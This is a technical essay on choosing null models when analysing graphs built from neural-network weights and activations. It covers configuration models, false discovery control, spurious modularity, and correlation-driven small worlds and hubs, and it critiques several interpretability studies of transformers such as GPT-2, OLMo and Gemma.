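The simplest null model is the uniform random graph, which places the same number of edges at random among the same nodes. With 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, the average degree is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3, so a node with 40 edges would almost never occur. Comparing a real graph with this model can show that its degrees are more uneven than random linking would make them, but that is true of most real networks. And if the real graph has hubs and the random graphs don't, most other statistics will differ too.

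The configuration model removes that problem by keeping every node's degree. Cut each edge in half, so that a node with four edges holds four loose ends, and then join the loose ends in random pairs. With m edges there are 2m loose ends. Each of node i's k_i ends has a chance of about k_j/2m of meeting one of node j's, so the expected number of edges between them is

k_i k_j / 2m

Take the earlier six-node example with edges A→B, A→C, A→D, A→F, B→E, C→E and E→F, and ignore the arrows. A has degree 4, E has degree 3 and there are 14 loose ends, so we should expect about 4 × 3/14 ≈ 0.86 edges between A and E, but there are none.

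Comparing a graph with the configuration model can show that hubs link to each other unusually often, that a node's betweenness is higher than its degree explains, or that the graph has communities. Researchers also use the model to look for motifs. The comparison can't show that a node's degree is surprising, because each random graph has exactly the same degrees as the original.

In a neural network, signals also run only from earlier layers to later ones. Karrer and Newman (2009), in *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*, give a version of the configuration model that keeps the order of the nodes, and they list feed-forward neural networks among its uses. The program goes through the nodes in order and joins each one's loose ends only to free ends on the permitted side. The expected number of edges from j to i is then

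(k_in(i) · k_out(j) / m) · f(i,j)

where the first factor is the value for a directed graph without an order and f corrects for the order.

The correction can be large. In the six-node example, F is the only node after E, so E's one outgoing edge must go to F and the expected number of edges from E to F is exactly 1. If we ignored the order, we would expect only 2 × 1/7 ≈ 0.29, since F has two incoming edges, and we could mistake the one real edge for a preference. Karrer and Newman also show that order alone can make the two ends of an edge resemble each other, for example in their degrees, which does not happen in the ordinary configuration model. A claim that hubs in a transformer connect preferentially to other hubs should therefore be tested against the ordered version. For attention heads, that version would also have to forbid edges within a layer.

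A random graph with given degrees can be drawn by giving equal probability to every way of joining loose ends or to every distinct graph. In a four-node example by Karrer and Newman, joining loose ends at random produces a graph with a double edge half as often as another graph with the same degrees. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) shows that the choice between the two methods makes no difference if double edges are forbidden, but can change the results considerably if they are allowed. The choice matters more for transformers than for most networks because a pair of heads can have up to three edges, through the queries, the keys and the values, so a study of heads should state which method it used.

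### Randomising the network itself

All these models shuffle a finished graph. With a neural network, researchers can also randomise the weights and rebuild the graph from them, which would be impossible with a brain.

One way is to rotate the directions in which a part reads or writes, as Wang does for the weight graph of GPT-2. The weight of an edge there, the coupling coefficient C, has a simple geometric meaning. A head writes along several directions with different strengths, and a later head reads along several others. Let q_l be the share of the writer's squared weight that lies on its direction l, p_k the reader's share on direction k, and θ_kl the angle between the two. Then

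C² = Σ p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, with weights that add up to 1.

In a space with d dimensions, the squared cosines between any direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the writer is rotated at random, no axis is favoured, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. A weighted average of these squared cosines also averages 1/d, whatever the weights are. Wang can therefore use one chance level, 1/768 in GPT-2 small, for both heads and neurons.

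The spread around that average does depend on the weights. A part that wrote equally strongly in all 768 directions would look the same after any rotation, so its C² would always be exactly 1/768. C² varies the most for a pair of neurons, because each has only one direction. Wang calculates the spread exactly for each pair, which gives a z-score without sampling.

Another way is to shuffle the weights, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Training changes both, so a network can differ from its untrained self for either reason. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) used shuffling on image classifiers. Trained networks were typically easier to divide into groups than untrained ones, and often, but less consistently, easier to divide than networks with the same weights shuffled. In an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020),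 the result varied by dataset. The researchers trained ten networks per dataset, deleted the small weights and compared each network with 320 shuffles of itself. On a dataset of clothing pictures, all ten networks were easier to divide than all their shuffles. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of animals and vehicles, only one network was easier to divide than all its shuffles, and five were harder to divide than all of theirs.

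An untrained network with the same architecture is the most direct comparison for a claim that a structure was learned, because anything it shows cannot come from the training data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" spots. The paper reports a similar test on an untrained language model, in which several components of the model's activity correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests removes the result in both cases. According to the paper, cases are harder when an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

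| Null model | What it keeps | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random graph | number of nodes and edges | degrees are more uneven than random linking makes them |
| Configuration model | every node's degree | nodes' choice of partners is not random |
| Ordered configuration model | in-degree, out-degree and order | the same, beyond what the direction of computation forces |
| Random rotation | how strongly each part reads and writes | two parts' directions are unusually aligned or unusually separate |
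| Shuffled weights | the sizes of the weights | the arrangement of the weights matters |
| Untrained network | the architecture | training produced the structure |

### Choosing 1,051 edges from 28,512

A null model for one edge does not settle how many edges to believe when there are thousands. If none of the 28,512 possible edges between GPT-2 small's heads were real and one accepted every edge with p < 0.05, about 1,426 would get through, more than the 1,051 that Wang kept. With neurons the numbers are more extreme. The chance that two random directions in GPT-2 small have a cosine beyond 0.2 is about one in 45 million, but there are 623 million pairs of neurons, so 14 should reach it by luck. (Wang found 140,927.)

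The strictest remedy is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which makes even one false edge unlikely but misses many real ones. Wang instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those accepted, with Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure.

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m candidate edges and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m.
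3. Accept the first k edges.

Each of the three types of connection between heads has 9,504 candidates. If the 100th smallest p-value is 0.0005, we would expect about five p-values that small by chance (9,504 × 0.0005). So about 5% of the 100 edges with the smallest p-values are probably false, and the procedure accepts all 100.

The p-values still depend on the null model, and random rotation was a nearly useless one here. In trained GPT-2 small, 47% of all head connections had a z-score of at least 2 against this null. Many others were far below chance, meaning the two heads use more separate directions than random ones would. Hardly any pair of trained heads is randomly oriented, so we learn little about a particular pair by rejecting that hypothesis.

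This is why Wang compared each pair with others of its own type and layer distance instead. In each such group the z-score is

z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the scores from the group's median, and the constant makes it equal to the standard deviation if the scores follow a bell curve. The median is useful because strong connections barely move it. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the strong pairs inflated the estimated spread up to fivefold, and 61% of the edges disappeared. Another robust measure of spread gave 987 edges, and 986 of them were among the 1,051.

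So the selection is stable if one accepts the method, but "5% false" has an unusual meaning here. An edge counts as false if its score is ordinary for its group, even if the network uses it. A pair of heads could communicate constantly and still fail the test because most pairs in its group are coupled just as strongly. The 5% figure also depends on ordinary scores following a bell curve. If they have a longer tail on the high side, more pairs with ordinary scores will pass.

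Wang's comparison with untrained networks is simpler and more convincing. In a newly initialised GPT-2, about 2% of pairs had z above 2 and 2% had z below −2, much as the rotation model predicts. In Pythia-160M, 61% of connections through the keys were above 2 after 1,000 training steps, and none were below −2. By the end of training, 27% were below −2. Training therefore produces both the strong couplings and the avoidance, and the avoidance develops later.

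### Does the head graph have communities?

Testing individual edges does not test the groups they form. Wang linked two heads if at least one of their three connections was selected, which gave a connected graph of 133 heads and 717 links. The Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups as long as this raises modularity, divided the heads into five communities with a modularity of 0.283.

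A clearly positive modularity is not enough to show that a graph has communities. Modularity already subtracts the share of edges that the configuration model would put inside the groups, but the program has searched an enormous number of divisions for the best one, and this search raises the value. Even the six-node example shows the effect. The groups {A, B, C, D} and {E, F} contain four of the seven edges, or 57%, and the nodes' degrees lead us to expect 54%, so the modularity is 0.03. If we move B to the second group without changing the graph, the groups still contain four edges, but the expected share drops to 50% and the modularity rises to 0.07.

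The gain from searching is much greater in larger graphs. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral consider a random graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of being linked. You can typically divide it into seven equal groups with about 36 links inside each, whereas groups chosen without looking at the links would have about eight. *Comparing community structure identification* gives a maximum modularity of 0.208 for a random network of 128 nodes and 1,024 links.

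Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, derived a formula for the modularity to expect in a uniform random graph with N nodes and linking probability p:

Q ≈ 0.97 √((1 − p) / pN)

For the 128-node network, the formula gives 0.23, which is slightly too high. For 133 nodes and 717 links, it gives 0.28, and a different formula by Guimerà and colleagues gives 0.27. Wang's value is 0.283, and it ranged from 0.264 to 0.285 over ten runs of the program. We would therefore expect a random graph of the same size to score about as well as GPT-2's heads.

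The communities may still be real, because the formulas assume that all links have equal weight and that any two nodes can be linked. Wang weighted each link by its number of selected connections, and heads in the same layer cannot be linked. A proper test, which Wang does not report, would rewire the graph many times while keeping its degrees, weights and layer order, run the same program each time and compare the best scores. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) recommends this kind of rewiring and warns that the random scores do not follow a bell curve, so counting how many random graphs score higher is safer than relying on a z-score.

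Other evidence suggests that the groups reflect more than chance. Different runs of the program mostly agreed on them, whereas a random graph tends to have many quite different divisions that score almost equally well. The five induction heads were in the same community in every run. Five heads drawn at random from the 133 would all share a community about once in 440 draws. That figure somewhat overstates how surprising the result is, because the induction heads sit in neighbouring layers and all read from the same earlier head.

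Even a modularity far above the random level would not show that the communities are meaningful. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) notes that very large networks can have extremely high modularity just because they are very different from a random graph with the same degrees. Suppose 10,000 nodes form a ring in which each is linked only to its two neighbours. Guimerà and colleagues' formula gives a modularity of 0.98, though every node is in exactly the same position and any boundary between groups is arbitrary. A deep network whose layers mostly connect to the next layer has a similar chain structure, so a program could cut it into blocks of layers and report them as communities. This did not happen in GPT-2, where every community spans at least eight of the twelve layers.

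### Removing the community

Wang's strongest evidence comes from ablating the 30-head community that contains the induction heads. Each test prompt is 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model cannot predict the first block but can copy the second, so the difference in loss between them measures copying. In GPT-2 small, this difference is 12.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Wang ablated each head by fixing its output at its average, which removes the information it carries but keeps the constant contribution that later layers depend on.

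As reported earlier, the ablation destroyed 94.7% of copying, while the most damaging of the five random control sets destroyed 4.9%. Five random sets cannot give a p-value below 1/6, but that hardly matters with a gap this wide. Loss on the first block barely changed, so the ablation stopped copying rather than just making the prompts harder in general. Loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51 nats, which is not negligible.

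The effects of ablating different parts of the community are not additive. Ablating the five induction heads destroyed 60.8%, and ablating the other 25 heads destroyed 72.9%. One of those 25 is the previous-token head, which marks each position with the token before it. Ablating the other 24 and leaving this head intact destroyed only 13.5%, less than one of the random control sets for those 24, which destroyed 36.1%. Ablating the previous-token head alone destroyed 1.9%. Ablating all 25 together therefore did far more damage than 13.5% and 1.9% would suggest, probably because some of the other 24 can replace the previous-token head when it is ablated.

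Wang repeated the test on five other models with two kinds of control. One matches the number of heads in each layer, and the other matches only the total number and uses only heads from outside the community. The table shows how much copying each ablation destroyed, with the median of five draws for the controls. (The layer-matched figure for GPT-2 small differs from the 1.9% reported earlier because the random draws are new.)

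| Model | Heads in the community | Community | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

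(Values above 100% mean that the copied block became harder to predict than the random one.)

The first two rows are clear. In GPT-Neo, however, removing 32 random heads from outside the community destroyed a median of 63.5% of copying, and removing layer-matched sets destroyed nearly all of it. Wang therefore treats this model as a caveat, not as evidence.

Pythia-2.8B is hard to test because its community includes more than half of the heads in 17 layers, which leaves too few other heads there for a separate control set matched by layer. Wang filled the gap with heads from the community, so 222 of the 443 control heads were members. Removing this control set destroyed 90.5% of the model's copying. That is weak evidence against the community's importance, but it suggests that removing about half of the community, along with other heads, is enough to stop copying. The size-matched control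 contains no members, and removing it destroyed only 2.9%, so the model can lose 443 of its 581 other heads and still copy. But these heads are spread differently over the layers, so the difference in damage could be due to the layers rather than to membership. A fairer test would compare the damage from removing members with the damage from removing an equal number of non-members in each layer, using as many as the smaller group allows. Even if only the removal of members did damage, this would narrow copying down only to a community that makes up 43% of the model's heads.

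Wang's other main result has a similar problem with its control. Pooling the couplings of all heads gives the directions in the residual stream that most heads share, and Wang picked the two that carry the most information about position relative to content. Deleting these two directions reduced copying by 82–96% in six models, while deleting two random directions reduced it by at most 3%. In the three Pythia models, however, deleting the two chosen directions also raised loss on ordinary text by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. A rise of 8 nats means the probability of the right next token falls about 3,000-fold on average, so the deletion severely damaged these models in general.

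Two random directions out of hundreds or thousands carry little information, so they are too easy a comparison. Directions that are important for other reasons make a better comparison. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main directions of positional information destroyed slightly more copying than deleting Wang's pair (87.9% against 85.9%) and did less general damage. In GPT-2 small, Wang's pair was much more selective. Deleting it destroyed 92.3% of copying and did 1.6 nats of general damage, while deleting the two directions in which activity varies most destroyed 87.4% and did 7.0 nats of damage.

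### What an untrained OLMo already has

Weight graphs of untrained models are at chance because their weights are random, but in functional graphs the architecture alone can make activity correlate. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested how much of the structure in functional graphs is learned, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. OLMo's developers also publish checkpoints from training, including the network before its first step.

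Fernando and Guitchounts use the entries of the residual stream as nodes and call them units. OLMo has 4,096 per layer. They ran 1,000 passages of text through the model, correlated every pair of units, and built a graph from each unit's 20 strongest correlations, positive or negative. They then divided the graph into communities. Separately, they computed each layer's Jacobian J, a table of how much a small change in each unit at the layer's input changes each unit at its output.

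They then replaced J with a coarse version that describes only how whole communities affect one another, and measured how much of J it captured. The null model was 100 random divisions into groups of the same sizes. Of all the models and training stages they tested, the untrained OLMo showed the largest effect. Its real communities captured more of J than the random groups did in all 32 layers, with a median z-score of 19.2.

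The researchers attribute it to the architecture. A likely reason is that each layer adds its result to the residual stream and otherwise passes every unit through unchanged. Units that are correlated before a layer therefore stay correlated after it, and a change in one community mostly stays in that community. Random groups of the same size are a fair null model for testing whether the communities are related to the computation at all, but they can't show that training created that relationship.

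A second test gave the opposite result. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated each unit's participation coefficient, which is high for units that bridge communities, and its amplification, which is how strongly the layer's output responds to a small change in that unit. In each layer, they compared the amplification of the 10% of units with the highest participation and the 10% with the lowest, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for testing many layers. In the untrained OLMo, no layer showed a significant difference. The high-participation units had significantly higher amplification in 14 of the 32 layers after 471,000 training steps, and in 24 after 1.41 million steps.

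The same graph therefore contains structure from both the architecture and training. The relationship between communities and how a layer responds is at least partly due to the architecture, while the special treatment of units between communities comes from training. A researcher who looked only at the trained model would have found both and could easily have credited both to learning. But the first test doesn't show that the trained and untrained communities contain the same units, so training may well determine which units belong together.

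The learned effect is also small. In the fully trained OLMo, the median difference between the two groups of units was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and this compares only the extremes. The link appeared in 24 layers of the trained OLMo when the preferred program was used to find the communities, but in only 4, 8 and 12 layers with three alternative programs. More importantly, the link was absent before training and grew during it with every program. However, the untrained results all come from a single set of random weights, and repeating the test with others would take little compute.

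The results in the other two models are mixed. In Llama, 16 of 32 layers showed the positive link, but only one layer did with one alternative program, and only three did with another. In Gemma, 4 of 42 layers showed a positive link and 13 showed a negative one, meaning that units between communities were amplified less.

Fernando and Guitchounts attribute the reversal to a property they call self-alignment. A layer has high self-alignment if its strongest output directions are also the input directions to which it is most sensitive. The link tended to be negative in layers where self-alignment was below about 0.1 and positive where it was above about 0.5. They looked for this explanation after seeing Gemma's results, so it needs testing on new models. The explanation is also incomplete, because almost all layers of the untrained OLMo have very high self-alignment but no link.

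Fernando and Guitchounts also checked whether the communities change most at the same layers as the Jacobian. They ran ten tests, using two measures on each of five models or training stages. Only two correlations had p-values below 0.05, a positive one in Gemma (p = 0.012) and a negative one in Llama (p = 0.046). Neither is significant after correction for ten tests, which would require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.005 or the second smallest to be at most 0.01. They concluded that there was no robust relationship and did not pursue it.

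## Can correlated activity alone produce hubs and small worlds?

Correlated activity alone can produce both hubs and small worlds, because the edges of a functional graph depend on one another. If neuron A correlates strongly with B, and B with C, then A and C must also be correlated to some degree. In the random graphs of the previous section, by contrast, almost any combination of edges is possible.

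Suppose both correlations are 0.8. Subtract each neuron's mean from its activity and treat the result as a long vector, so that the correlation between two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°. A and C can therefore be at most about 74° apart, which means that they correlate at 0.28 or more. If both correlations are at least θ, the third is at least

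2θ² − 1

as Areshenkoff explains in *Spurious modular structure in functional brain networks* (2018). This limit is positive once θ exceeds about 0.71.

The correlation between A and C is usually well above the lower limit. It falls to 0.28 only if the parts of A and C that B does not account for are perfectly anticorrelated. If A and C have nothing in common except B, they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With a cut-off of 0.6, the graph then shows a triangle, although the real relationships form a chain from A through B to C.

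### Small worlds in randomly wired systems

Triangles matter because they raise the clustering coefficient, C. To compute it, take each node, find the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves neighbours, and average over all nodes. In 1998 Watts and Strogatz used the name "small world" for networks with much more clustering than a random graph but similarly short paths. A common summary is the small-world index

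σ = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

where L is the average length of the shortest paths and "rand" marks the values for a random graph with as many nodes and edges. Values well above 1 count as small-world. Many people associate such networks with efficient communication, and neuroscientists soon found them in the brain. Achard, Salvador and colleagues (2006), in *A Resilient, Low-Frequency, Small-World Human Brain Functional Network*, for example, correlated the activity of 90 brain regions and applied a cut-off.

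Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore showed in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (2012) that correlation by itself makes networks more clustered than random graphs. Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš demonstrated the effect on a system whose wiring they knew in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (2012). They simulated 100 units and gave each pair a 10% chance of a connection. A unit's value at each step depended on its own previous value, those of the units connected to it, and noise. After 300 steps, they correlated every pair of units and kept as many of the strongest correlations as there were real connections.

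The wiring had a clustering coefficient of 0.108, and the correlation graph had one of 0.236. Paths were about equally long (2.16 and 2.31 steps), so the correlation graph had a small-world index of 2.04 even though the wiring was completely random. When Hlinka and colleagues varied the settings, the index exceeded 1 in almost all cases and was sometimes much higher, reaching the hundreds, or about 10 if they counted only connected graphs. It also rose as the cut-off became stricter, so the indices of two networks are hardly comparable unless their graphs are equally dense.

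The group later tested this on brain scans from 84 volunteers. Hlinka, Hartman and colleagues summarise the 2017 result in *Small-world property of functional connectivity revisited*. The average small-world index was 2.33. They then fitted a simple model in which each region's activity depends on the previous activity of all regions, and data simulated from it gave 2.32. When they randomly scrambled the fitted influences between regions, the index was still 2.18, a small but statistically significant difference. This index would therefore have been nearly as high without small-world wiring, though the brain may well have such wiring. The result held for another way of dividing the brain into regions, but not fully for other measures of dependence.

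Independent signals can produce a small-world graph if the recordings are short, as *Unraveling Spurious Properties of Interaction Networks* (2012) reports. Areshenkoff generated 150 series of random noise, each 100 steps long, and smoothed them as researchers smooth brain scans. Smooth series often drift up or down together by chance, so large correlations become common. Over 20% of pairs tested as significant, when only 5% should have. Graphs made from the smoothest series had clear communities and more than twice as many triangles as graphs with the same number of edges made from the least smooth series.

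Longer recordings remove these chance correlations, but they don't stop real correlations from forming triangles. Hlinka and colleagues calculated the result for infinitely long series from their system, and the bias remained. In the simulations in *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data*, the small-world index even seemed to rise with more observations. For a language model, a million tokens is a long recording, but it contains far fewer than a million independent observations because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style.

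Researchers have reported small worlds in artificial networks on similar evidence. In *Functional Network*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022) correlated the activity of neurons in small image classifiers with two or three hidden layers and kept the strongest links. They concluded that deep networks have a functional organisation like the brain's, which transmits information efficiently using few resources. A high small-world index cannot support that conclusion, because Hlinka's randomly wired system also had one. An edge in such a graph is also only a statistical relationship, so signals need not travel along a short path between two neurons.

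*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for language models, with attention heads as nodes and the similarity of their activations as edge weights. If that similarity is a correlation or a cosine, it has the same bias towards triangles. The paper also scores heads by their connections within and between communities, and uses the scores to decide how heavily to prune each part of a model. Across six models, this preserved performance better than competing ways of distributing the pruning, and reduced perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by up to 20%. The scores therefore seem to contain useful information about the heads, but they could do so even if the graph has no more triangles than correlation alone would create.

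### How frequent features become hubs

Another problem with graphs of transcoder features is that some features fire far more often than others. The Gemma 3 features that Shabalin and Piotrowski plot, for example, range from rare to frequent. Researchers often link two features if they fire on the same tokens, so frequent features get more links by chance.

If features i and j fire independently on shares p_i and p_j of N tokens, we should expect them to fire together on

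N p_i p_j

tokens. Over a million tokens, two features that each fire on 5% of tokens will co-fire about 2,500 times. Two that fire on 0.1% will co-fire once, and a 5% feature and a 0.1% feature will co-fire 50 times.

Suppose we take 100 of the frequent features and 900 of the rare ones, all independent, and link every pair that co-fires at least 20 times. Each frequent feature will be linked to all 999 others. Each rare feature will be linked to the 100 frequent ones and almost certainly to no other rare one, so the frequent features are hubs. The graph's clustering coefficient is about 0.92, compared with 0.19 for a random graph with as many edges, and the average path in both is only 1.81 steps. The small-world index is therefore 4.8, even though the features are independent.

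Comparing this graph with the configuration model, which keeps every node's degree, would show that the degrees alone account for the small world. Only one graph without double edges has these degrees, so every rewired version is identical to the original and has the same clustering. The comparison can't show that the hubs are an artefact, because the rewired versions have the same hubs. That requires examining the firing rates.

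### Corrections and what they cost

The obvious correction is to compare the number of co-firings with the number expected. Different ways of doing this give high scores to different pairs. The table shows three pairs over a million tokens.

| Pair | Expected | Observed | Observed / expected | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire on 5% of tokens | 2,500 | 2,750 | 1.1 | 0.005 |
| One fires on 5%, the other on 0.1% and never without the first | 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.14 |
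| Both fire on 0.1%, a tenth of the time together | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 |

The raw count ranks the top pair first, even though its features are almost unrelated, while the ratio ranks the bottom pair first. Ratios are unreliable for rare features, because two independent features expected to co-fire once have an 8% chance of co-firing at least three times. A layer with 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, so if they were all this rare and independent, about 11 million would co-fire at least three times as often as expected.

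Correlation between the features' records of ones and zeros ranks the middle pair first. It averages zero for independent features, however often they fire, which removes the false hubs of the previous example. But the middle pair's 0.14 is the highest correlation that features with those two firing rates can reach, so a cut-off of 0.2 would leave them unlinked even when the rarer one never fires without the other. Such a graph tends to group features by how often they fire, and a reader could mistake those groups for communities with a shared function.

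Testing each pair of features for significance also gives frequent features more edges, even if every pair is equally strongly related. An excess of 10% over chance is easy to detect when a pair is expected to co-occur 2,500 times and impossible to detect when it is expected to co-occur once.

Partial correlation deals with the triangles. It measures how far A and C still correlate once one has removed what B explains:

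r(AC|B) = (r_AC − r_AB r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

In the chain above, where r_AC is 0.64, the partial correlation between A and C is exactly zero, so the false edge disappears. With many nodes, the calculation for each pair removes the influence of all the others at once. This requires a good estimate of the whole correlation matrix, which is hard to get if the nodes are numerous or nearly duplicate one another. Zhang and colleagues considered partial correlation and rejected it for this reason. Pushing weak or uncertain links towards zero may help. In the brain simulations in *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data*, two methods that do this generally came closest to the true small-world index.

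Partial correlation can also remove real relationships and create false ones. If a dictionary contains two near-copies of a feature, controlling for either copy removes the other's links, so a hub may disappear from the graph. If A and C are independent and B is their sum, holding B fixed gives A and C a partial correlation of −1. *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* reports that methods that analyze many series together largely overcome the small-world bias, most reliably when the recordings are long.

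Another approach is to build surrogate data, which keep each node's own behaviour but break its relationships with the others. For a language model, one could shift each feature's record along the text by a different random distance. Each feature would still fire as often as before and in the same bursts, so any hubs in the new graph could only come from those firing rates and bursts. In a study of zebrafish brains, *Multiplane Calcium Imaging Reveals Disrupted Development of Network Topology* divided the clustering coefficient by its average over 100 graphs from randomised recordings, and adjusted the cut-off so that these graphs were as dense as the real one.

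Surrogates like these control well for firing rates but poorly for triangles, because triangles come from real correlations and sliding the records destroys them. With a million tokens, hardly any of the surrogate correlations would reach an ordinary cut-off. Lowering the cut-off until the surrogate graph was dense enough would mean comparing strong relationships with noise. Hlinka's scrambled model is a better control for triangles because it keeps the nodes correlated and randomises only which node influences which. It also takes much more computation, since one layer of 16,384 features would require fitting 268 million coefficients.

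*A Path Already Walked* (2026) argues that researchers who borrow measures from neuroscience must state which graph and null model they use, and that small-world claims need a null model of matching density. These are sensible minimum requirements, but matching density is not enough for a correlation graph, because Hlinka's randomly wired system scored twice as high as a random graph of matching density.

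### Hubs and the size of their community

Correlation graphs can also produce misleading hubs when all nodes are equally active. If a group of neurons follow the same signal, they all correlate with one another, so each neuron's degree is close to the size of its group. A neuron in a group of 40 will have about 39 edges without having any special role in that group. Another neuron might have five neighbours in each of four groups, which gives it only 20 edges but a participation coefficient of 0.75, compared with zero for the neuron in the large group. If "hub" is meant to suggest a part that connects different systems, the second neuron fits better, even though its degree is lower.

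*Cortical hubs revealed by intrinsic functional connectivity* (2009) mapped hubs in the brain by the degree of each location in a correlation graph. Several such studies found hubs in the default mode system, a set of regions that are active together when people rest. Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks*, showed that using degree may have identified parts of large brain systems instead of hubs.

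Power and colleagues also proposed a replacement for the earlier hubs. They looked for regions whose links spread over several systems, and separately for places where several systems lie within a small volume. The two methods agreed on a set of regions that differed from those hubs. This agreement is valuable because one method relies on links and the other on location. Power and colleagues also used the new map to make predictions, for example about what damage to these regions should do.

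Neuropsychologists later tested that prediction in 30 patients. The 19 with damage to the proposed hubs had severe and widespread cognitive problems, while the 11 with damage to high-degree regions had narrower ones. In two larger groups, of 402 and 102 patients, Reber, Hwang and colleagues (2021, *Cognitive impairment after focal brain lesions*) found only a weak and inconsistent association between impairment and damage to regions with a high participation coefficient. Six other measures of hubs in grey matter were similarly weak predictors. Damage to white matter with many connections running through it predicted impairment better. The criticism of degree therefore still holds, but the evidence that participation identifies the regions people most need is mixed.

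The same objection applies to studies of language models that rank hubs by degree in a correlation graph, as Zheng and colleagues do. These studies could check for this simply by reporting the size of each hub's community and comparing the hub with other members of it. The participation coefficient would also help, but it depends on how one draws the communities, as the results for OLMo showed.

### The Connectome of a Large Language Model

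All these artefacts are relevant to *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, a paper by Deng and Jin at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Deng and Jin use transcoders from the public collection *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which provide 16,384 features for each MLP layer of two small Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They ran a million tokens of educational web text through the models and linked features in the same layer that were active together. They report that the graphs of both models have four properties known from the cortex, at similar values: small-world structure, communities, scale-free hubs, and differences between structural and functional connections.

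The abstract doesn't mention a null model, a correction for firing rates or a comparison with an untrained network. Deng and Jin may have used such controls, since abstracts have little room to describe them. If they used none, all four findings could have more ordinary explanations.

The small world is the easiest to explain away, since either triangles among real correlations or differences in firing rate would be enough to produce it. Firing rates could also account for the scale-free hubs. Suppose the features in a layer fire independently, and doubling any firing-rate threshold halves the number of features above it. Suppose also that two features are linked if they fire together more than a fixed number of times. A feature that fires twice as often then needs partners that fire only half as often, and twice as many features qualify, so its degree doubles. The number of features with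 more than k edges therefore halves whenever k doubles, which is a power law, until features run out of possible partners. Even if the degrees in Gemma fit a power law perfectly, that would not show that the hubs organise anything.

The communities are more believable. Smoothed noise can produce communities in short recordings, but strong correlations over a million tokens are unlikely to be luck. Deng and Jin report that their communities and hubs have readable meanings, arranged from tokenization through syntax to semantics and word forms. Meaningful groups would be hard to get from noise, but they would also be unsurprising, since two features that respond to French text will fire together whatever the network does with them.

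If the functional graph contains artefacts that the structural graph lacks, we should expect structural and functional connections to differ. They also differ in networks unrelated to the cortex, such as the simple classifiers that La Malfa and colleagues studied.

Many of the cortical values also come from correlation graphs, which further weakens the comparison with the cortex. In Hlinka's brain model, much of the small-world index survives when the wiring is scrambled at random. If Gemma and the cortex both score about 2, the shared method may be the reason. The Gemma paper also reports a fractal dimension of about 1.35 within communities. Fractal dimension measures how the number of patches needed to cover a graph depends on patch size. No artefact described here obviously predicts that value, but one would need to know the value for a surrogate graph before crediting it to learning.

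The most useful control would be to shift each feature's record along the million tokens by a different amount. This would take little compute and show how many of the hubs come from firing rates alone. Testing an untrained Gemma would be harder, because the existing transcoders describe the trained model's computation and researchers would have to train new ones.

### Modules that passed a causal test

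An earlier study with the same first author made narrower claims and tested them by intervention. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of features that represent a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of". They built their graphs from single prompts to Gemma 2 2B.

1. At each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active on at least one token.
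2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activity over the prompt correlates above 0.9.
3. Delete features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text.
4. Treat each connected piece of what remains as a candidate module.

Deleting frequent features addresses the firing-rate problem by removing false hubs, but it also removes any real hub that is often active. Edges only run between neighbouring layers, so the graph can't contain triangles and the small-world bias doesn't arise.

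The correlations themselves are weak evidence. A typical prompt has about 30 tokens, and two features that fire only on the word "China" will correlate perfectly. The residual stream also carries information from one layer to the next, so chains of correlated features across layers should be common even where they do nothing. Deng and colleagues therefore ablated each module they found in the graph and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect.

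They then tried to change the model's answers with differently worded prompts. When they ablated the China module and amplified the Nigeria module, the model answered "English" to a question about China's language. The table shows how often such changes worked.

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
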